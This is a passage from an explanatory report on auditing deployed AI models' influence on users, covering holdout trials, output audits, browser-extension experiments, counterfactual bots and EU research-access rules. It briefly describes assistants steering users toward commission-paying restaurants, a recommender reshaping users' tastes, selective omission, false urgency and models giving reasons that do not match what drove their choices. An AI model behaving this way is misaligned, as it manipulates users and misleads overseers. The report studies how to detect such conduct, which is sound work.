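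The researchers wanted to know whether ads make Facebook less valuable to its users. They surveyed 53,166 people in 13 countries and offered each one a randomly chosen sum, from $5 to $100 in the United States, to stop using Facebook for a month. They carried out a random 2% of the choices so that the answers could have real consequences. The median person wanted $31.95 in the group without ads and $31.04 in the group with them. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval ran from $3.06 less with ads to $1.25 more.

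Even with nine years of data, the answer can depend on which outcome is measured. People who saw advertisements spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, possibly because clicking on an advertisement takes them to another site. A company that judged the trial by time spent would conclude that advertisements make the service worse, but the survey found no detectable loss.

The survey also covered only people who had used Facebook in the past month, so it missed anyone who had left because of the advertisements. This could make the advertisements look less harmful than they are. Four of the seven researchers worked for Facebook's parent company, Meta, and a fifth had worked there during the study.

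A longer holdout doesn't remove interference either. People who see no advertisements still hear about products from friends who do, and the advertisements shown to everyone else pay for the service. The trial therefore measures the effect of removing advertisements for some Facebook users while the rest still see them, not what would happen if Facebook stopped showing them altogether. It also tests only two levels, almost none and the normal amount, so it can't show whether doubling the number would bother people.

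The same kind of holdout could measure how years of suggestions affect an assistant's users. But the assistant would change many times during that period, so the result would be the combined effect of all its versions, including ones that no longer exist.

### The cost and ethics of withholding help

The smaller of the restaurant holdouts described earlier withheld suggestions from about 420 people. With an uplift of 6 percentage points, that means about 25 fewer bookings. The restaurant lost revenue, and perhaps the company did too, but the users were not necessarily worse off, because they may have had an equally good evening elsewhere. Facebook's holdout probably costs the company money while sparing people advertisements that many would rather not see.

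A holdout is harder to justify when the help matters more. One of METR's developers compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. If an assistant normally warns people that two of their medicines are dangerous together, withholding the warning at random could injure someone, and the company already has good reason to think the warning helps. The company can compare two versions of the warning instead.

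The case for a holdout is strongest when nobody knows whether a suggestion helps. The sleep-reminder videos kept people up later, but without a control group the platform might never have found out. Because the videos were short and well meant, it would have been easy to argue for sending them to everyone. The people who got them were worse off than those who didn't, and on a platform with over 400 million daily users, a tenth of registered users is tens of millions of people.

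A company can reduce the burden of a holdout by withholding only suggestions that users didn't ask for, and by ending the holdout once it has an answer. It can also release a new feature to a random half of users a month before the rest. Everyone eventually gets the feature, but the comparison won't include effects that take more than a month to appear.

Consent is harder to reconcile with good measurement. The participants in the X trial agreed to take part and were paid, and a university ethics committee approved the study. People in Facebook's holdout don't know they are in it. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* notes that critics have objected to online experiments because they require so little consent. But when people are free to refuse, those who would lose most by going without can be the first to do so, as METR found.

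One alternative is to invite a random half of users to turn suggestions off for a month. The invitation has to be random because people who turn suggestions off on their own may never have followed them anyway, so comparing them with people who leave them on brings back the original problem. If 10% turn them off because of the invitation, and bookings in the invited half fall by 0.6 points, the uplift among those people is 0.6/0.1, or 6 points. Nobody loses suggestions against their will, but the result applies only to people who are willing to give them up.

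## How could a company or an outsider audit a deployed assistant?

A company can withhold its assistant's suggestions at random and see what users do without them. Outsiders usually can't, so they study what the assistant writes, change what volunteers see in their browsers, test it with bots, or ask for the company's data.

### A protocol for the restaurant assistant

The steps below combine methods from the published studies. They are a construction for this example, not an established standard.

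1. Write down the question before collecting data. Here it is how much an unrequested suggestion raises the share of users who book the suggested restaurant within a week, compared with no suggestion. The estimand, the exact quantity to estimate, is the average uplift across all occasions on which the assistant has picked a restaurant to suggest.
2. Log every such occasion, whether or not the user sees the suggestion. Record the restaurant, its wording in the answer, any commission it pays, the version of the model, the probability of showing the suggestion and the result of the random draw.
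3. Withhold one suggestion in ten at random for a month.
4. Separately, assign a small random group of new users to get no unrequested suggestions for their first six months.
5. Count bookings through any channel after a week. The morning after, ask a random sample from both groups how their evening was, including people who booked nothing. After the six months, switch suggestions off for the comparison group too, and see what both groups choose unaided.
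6. Fix the groups to compare in advance. Here they are regulars and newcomers, and restaurants that do and don't pay commission.
7. Report every outcome and group named in the plan, including those with no detectable effect, and how many users left each group.

Steps 3 and 4 need different users, because one measures the effect of a single suggestion and the other measures the effect of months of suggestions. Detecting a lasting difference of 2 percentage points takes about 7,400 users in each long-term group. For a service that gains a million users a year, each group would be under 1% of a year's sign-ups. If users ask for a recommendation, the company can show the assistant's second choice instead of nothing, but this measures a different effect, so the company needs to report it separately.

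Suppose the assistant picks a restaurant 60,000 times in the month, and half of those restaurants pay commission. The main results might be:

| Restaurants | Booked when suggested | Booked when withheld | Uplift | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay commission | 33% | 24% | 9 points | 7.4 to 10.6 |
| Pay no commission | 27% | 24% | 3 points | 1.4 to 4.6 |
| All | 30% | 24% | 6 points | 4.9 to 7.1 |

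These intervals are calculated as if every occasion were independent, so they are too narrow if the same people appear many times. If suggestions never discouraged anyone from booking the suggested restaurant, they caused 27% of the bookings that followed a suggestion of a paying restaurant and 11% of those that followed a suggestion of a non-paying one.

A company that audits itself can drop an unfavorable outcome without disclosing it. An outside auditor could reduce that risk by holding the audit plan and generating the random draws.

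Even a simple randomized trial needs good records. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses a trial in which The Washington Post randomly added an AI answer above its search results for some of 37,561 readers. The trial ran from 1 October to 7 November 2024, across a presidential election, and the share of readers who got the answer varied from day to day. Readers who arrived on different days probably wanted different things, so a raw comparison could confuse the effect of the answer with the effect of the date. The two groups differed slightly before their first search, by more than chance would explain. Adjusting for this barely changed the results, but the researchers still had to assume that readers assigned on the same day were otherwise comparable. A log of each day's assignment probabilities makes that assumption much easier to check.

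### Auditing what the assistant writes

Anyone with access to a model can send it many prompts, change one thing at a time and record the answers. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs*, Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues (2026) put more than 2,000 questions to versions of Gemini, GPT and DeepSeek. The questions covered ten topics, such as running shoes and hotel chains, and imitated different kinds of customer, such as people on a budget or people who care about the environment. Another model extracted the top five recommendations from each answer five times, and the researchers combined the results by vote. Gemini and GPT markedly favoured American brands and places for every kind of customer, while DeepSeek was more balanced. Whether that is a bias depends on how often those brands and places should be recommended, which is hard to decide for topics like weekend destinations.

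Baig, Gillani and Ali (2026) avoided this difficulty in *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* by inventing the hotels. They had twelve models each choose repeatedly from lists of five, and randomised every hotel's features and its place in the list. A model would choose a hotel with no advantage 20% of the time.

| Feature of the hotel | Change in its chance of being recommended |
|---|---|
| Top guest rating | +31.6 points |
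| High price | −30.0 points |
| Environmental certificate | +11.6 points |
| Many reviews | +8.3 points |
| Part of a chain | −1.8 points |
| Management replies to reviews | +0.1 points |

Being first in the list raised a hotel's chance of being chosen about as much as a price cut of $12 a night, although list position carries no information about the hotel. In one model, this effect was about ten times the average. The reasons the models gave for their choices only partly matched the features that affected those choices. The models rarely mentioned list position, and they cited brand far more than its tiny effect justified. An auditor therefore shouldn't rely on an assistant's own account of why it recommended something. The trial covers only the choice among five given hotels, so it can't show which hotels an assistant would have found by itself.

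An audit that uses a fresh account could miss much of what real users see, because assistants remember things about their users. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, Hagar (2026) gave six models identical search results about the 2026 American midterm elections and varied only a short note about the user. A note that the user liked a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources. A note that the user distrusted mainstream media raised citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy claims by 6.3 points. Hagar ran the models in open-source software that lets a researcher control the memory, and commercial assistants may store and use memories differently.

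None of these audits measures what people do with the advice. An auditor can connect the two with a simple product:

extra bookings per user = rise in the chance that the assistant names the restaurant × uplift from naming it

If changing a restaurant's listing raises its chance of being mentioned from 20% to 25%, and a mention raises the chance of a booking by 6 percentage points, the change produces 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003 extra bookings per user, or three per 1,000 users. An output audit can estimate the 5-point rise in mentions, but estimating the 6-point effect on bookings requires a study of people. This calculation assumes that the additional mentions increase bookings as much as the existing ones do, which may be wrong if the additional mentions go to users whom the restaurant suits less.

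### Changing what volunteers see

A browser extension can alter a web page before the user sees it, so researchers can randomise what people see without the company's help. Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, did this with the AI-written summaries that Google places among its search results. They recruited 1,065 Americans and followed them for two weeks. For a random group, the extension removed every summary and moved the other results up to fill the gap. It still recorded when Google had produced a summary, so the researchers could compare like with like:

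| Type of search | Clicks per search, summary shown | Clicks per search, summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Google produced a summary | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Google produced no summary | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The table counts clicks on ordinary links to other websites. In the first row, the summaries cut clicks by 38% (39.8% in the researchers' later account in ProMarket). The second row serves as a check because the extension changed nothing there, and the small difference could be chance. More than 95% of participants noticed no change to their search page or weren't sure. Those who lost the summaries rated their searches as highly as everyone else did.

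*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) had studied the same thing by observing people's browsing without changing it. People clicked on a result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary and 15% of visits to pages without one, but the researchers did not draw a causal conclusion, because Google produces summaries for some kinds of question more than others. Among trial participants who still saw summaries, simply comparing searches with and without one gives a gap of 0.25 clicks per search (0.63 minus 0.38), almost exactly the effect the trial measured. For the share of searches that end without a click, the same comparison gives a gap of 22 points, while the trial measured an effect of 18. Without the trial, nobody could have known that the simple comparison was nearly right in this case.

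Agarwal and Sen also redirected a third group to Google's conversational search, but many in that group uninstalled the extension or found ways around it. The researchers treat those results as exploratory. An extension can quietly remove a feature, but making people use a different assistant for two weeks is much harder.

Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2025), in *Vertical Integration and Consumer Choice*, used a browser extension to hide Amazon's own brands from shoppers. For a second group, the extension hid a random set of products instead, which separated the effect of losing those brands from that of having fewer options. People without Amazon's brands picked products with similar prices, ratings and delivery times. They didn't search longer or spend more time at other shops.

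Extensions reach only some users. Of the people who answered the Amazon study's recruitment survey, 52% shopped mainly on a computer, and 76% of those used Chrome, so about 40% could have taken part. Extensions also miss anyone who uses an assistant through a phone app, and a chatbot's answer is harder to edit cleanly than a page of products. Because volunteers have usually used the service for years, hiding something measures the effect of removing it, not of introducing it. Longer trials are possible, at least in principle. *The Long-Term Effects of Personalization* describes a three-month trial with 500 people, in which a random group sees generic YouTube recommendations in place of some personalised ones.

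### Bots that start from real histories

Researchers who can't recruit enough volunteers of the right kind can build bots that imitate them. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube’s recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) took 125 viewing histories from a large panel of Americans, mostly from people who watched far-right videos. Four bots watched the first 60 videos of each history, so that YouTube would treat them as the same person. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three watched only what YouTube recommended. One chose the top video in the sidebar, another a random video from the sidebar, and the third a random video from the homepage.

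On average, the bots that followed recommendations watched less partisan videos than the bot that copied the person, and the gap was widest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. In a second experiment, bots switched from a far-right history to a moderate one. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 videos, but a few remained on the homepage after 90. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that recommendations, if anything, have a moderating influence.

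This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube leads passive viewers towards extremes, at least since the company changed its system in 2019. It is weaker evidence about preferences, because the real histories come from people who were also seeing recommendations. Suppose an assistant names restaurants at €20, €30 and €40 a head, and Maria always takes the most expensive. A bot that picks at random spends €30 on average, €10 less than she does, so the assistant looks like a moderating influence. But if Maria would have spent €25 without the assistant, it has raised her spending by €15. The bots can't reveal this, because none of them shows what she would do without suggestions. They also have no tastes that could change. The researchers also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, which may have affected how YouTube responded.

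### What EU law lets researchers see

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers access to data from the platforms and search engines it designates as "very large", which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. European Commission guidance (2025) describes two routes. Article 40(12) lets researchers who meet certain conditions, including some at non-profit bodies, get data that is already public on the service. Article 40(4) lets researchers apply for non-public data through a national regulator, which must vet them before they get access.

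The second route could supply much of what an audit needs. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025) lists examples of data that researchers can request, including records of what individual users saw and did, the data behind personalised recommendations, and the results of A/B tests, in which a company compares versions of a product by assigning users to them at random. A company can't automatically refuse a request on commercial grounds, but it can ask to amend a request for data that doesn't exist. Researchers also can't use their right to data to order an experiment, so if a company has never withheld its suggestions at random, they get only logs that can't show whether the suggestions predicted users' choices or caused them.

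Applicants also have to belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and study a "systemic risk", such as harm to elections, public health or minors. A study of restaurant bookings might not qualify. The rules also don't cover an assistant with only a few million users.

The rules have only recently started to cover chatbots. ChatGPT became a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 and has until January 2027 to meet the additional obligations, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. The designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine's *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (2026). Most people also use ChatGPT without searching the web, and it is unclear how far the obligations extend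 to those uses. Vermeulen and Lemoine think ordinary chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess. If it doesn't, the rules might cover a restaurant recommendation only when ChatGPT finds the restaurant by searching the web.

The Weizenbaum Institute reports that researchers using the public-data route in its first year met inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025) finds that legal, technical and organisational barriers still hold research back. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that the non-profit AlgorithmWatch is nevertheless using the non-public route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites.

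### When should uplift cause concern?

A useful assistant changes some of its users' choices, so an auditor needs a way to tell help from manipulation. One option is to check whether the effects favour the provider. In the invented audit above, suggestions raise bookings by 9 points at restaurants that pay commission and by 3 points at the others. An auditor can detect this difference without deciding what is good for Maria, and a company has most reason to steer people when it earns a commission.

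This may have an innocent explanation, though. New restaurants might be more willing to pay commission, and a suggestion has more effect when people haven't heard of the place. The company could test this by hiding commissions from the assistant on a random half of occasions. If the picks, the wording and the uplift stay the same, the assistant isn't responding to the commissions it sees, although it could still have learned to favour certain restaurants in training.

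A provider's interest can also coincide with its users'. Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay, in *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, found that Amazon ranked its own brands above similar-looking products. Yet in later work they estimate that removing those brands would reduce consumer surplus, the value people get from a purchase beyond what they pay, by 5.5%. Moving the brands down the results would also leave shoppers slightly worse off, because some people prefer them and like finding them quickly. The researchers inferred what people value from what they choose, so their model would tend to count a successfully steered purchase as a benefit. (Fradkin took a job at Amazon after completing the research.) A test of the provider's interest can also miss harm to users. It would have passed the chatbot that left people with less enjoyable New York events, because the chatbot had no commercial reason to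 do so.

An auditor can also check whether users endorse their choice once they know the relevant facts, including who paid for the suggestion. This judges the assistant by the user's own standards and distinguishes suggestions users are glad they followed from those they regret. But a high endorsement rate among everyone who accepted is weak evidence that the suggestions helped the people they influenced. Of 100 users who see the restaurant suggestion, 30 book, and 24 of those would have gone anyway. If all 24 are happy and three of the other six regret going, 90% of the people who booked endorse their choice, even though half of the bookings that the suggestion caused were mistakes.

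The holdout solves this problem. Per 100 users, those in the holdout made 24 bookings they were happy with and none they regretted, while those who saw the suggestion made 27 they were happy with and three they regretted. So the suggestion added three bookings of each kind. Asking everyone about their evening, as in step 5, also captures what people did instead of booking.

A deeper weakness of endorsement is that influence can produce it. People may come to like whatever they think they chose. In the simulation described earlier, a recommender made its users easy to satisfy by changing their tastes, and those users would presumably have endorsed the result. An auditor can partly guard against this by asking people before the trial what they want from an evening out, and judging their later choices against those answers as well. Regret also depends partly on luck, since a good suggestion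 can lead to a bad meal. That matters less in a large trial, because the holdout's evenings go wrong by chance too.

An auditor could also ask whether the assistant influences users through accurate information. Telling Maria about a good restaurant she didn't know helps her choose by her own standards, but falsely claiming that it is nearly full doesn't. To test this, the company could show everyone the same verified facts about the restaurant and add the assistant's recommendation for a random half. If that half chooses the restaurant more often, something other than those facts caused the increase. Persuasive wording had this kind of effect in the sustainable-products experiments.

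But accurate statements can still mislead by leaving things out, as when the headphones assistant asked only about the sponsored product's strength. This criterion can also rule out harmless help. A reminder to renew financial aid may give students no new information, and a form the assistant has already filled in mainly saves effort. The recommendation itself can also be informative if users have good reason to trust the assistant's judgement.

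The provider's interest is probably most useful for deciding where to look, because it is easy to check and doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the outcome. Endorsement, compared with a holdout, is the best of the three at showing whether users were worse off. In the restaurant audit, the 9 points alone wouldn't establish manipulation, but they would be a serious concern if the gap between paying and non-paying restaurants shrank when the company hid commissions from the assistant, and if people regretted most of the extra bookings.
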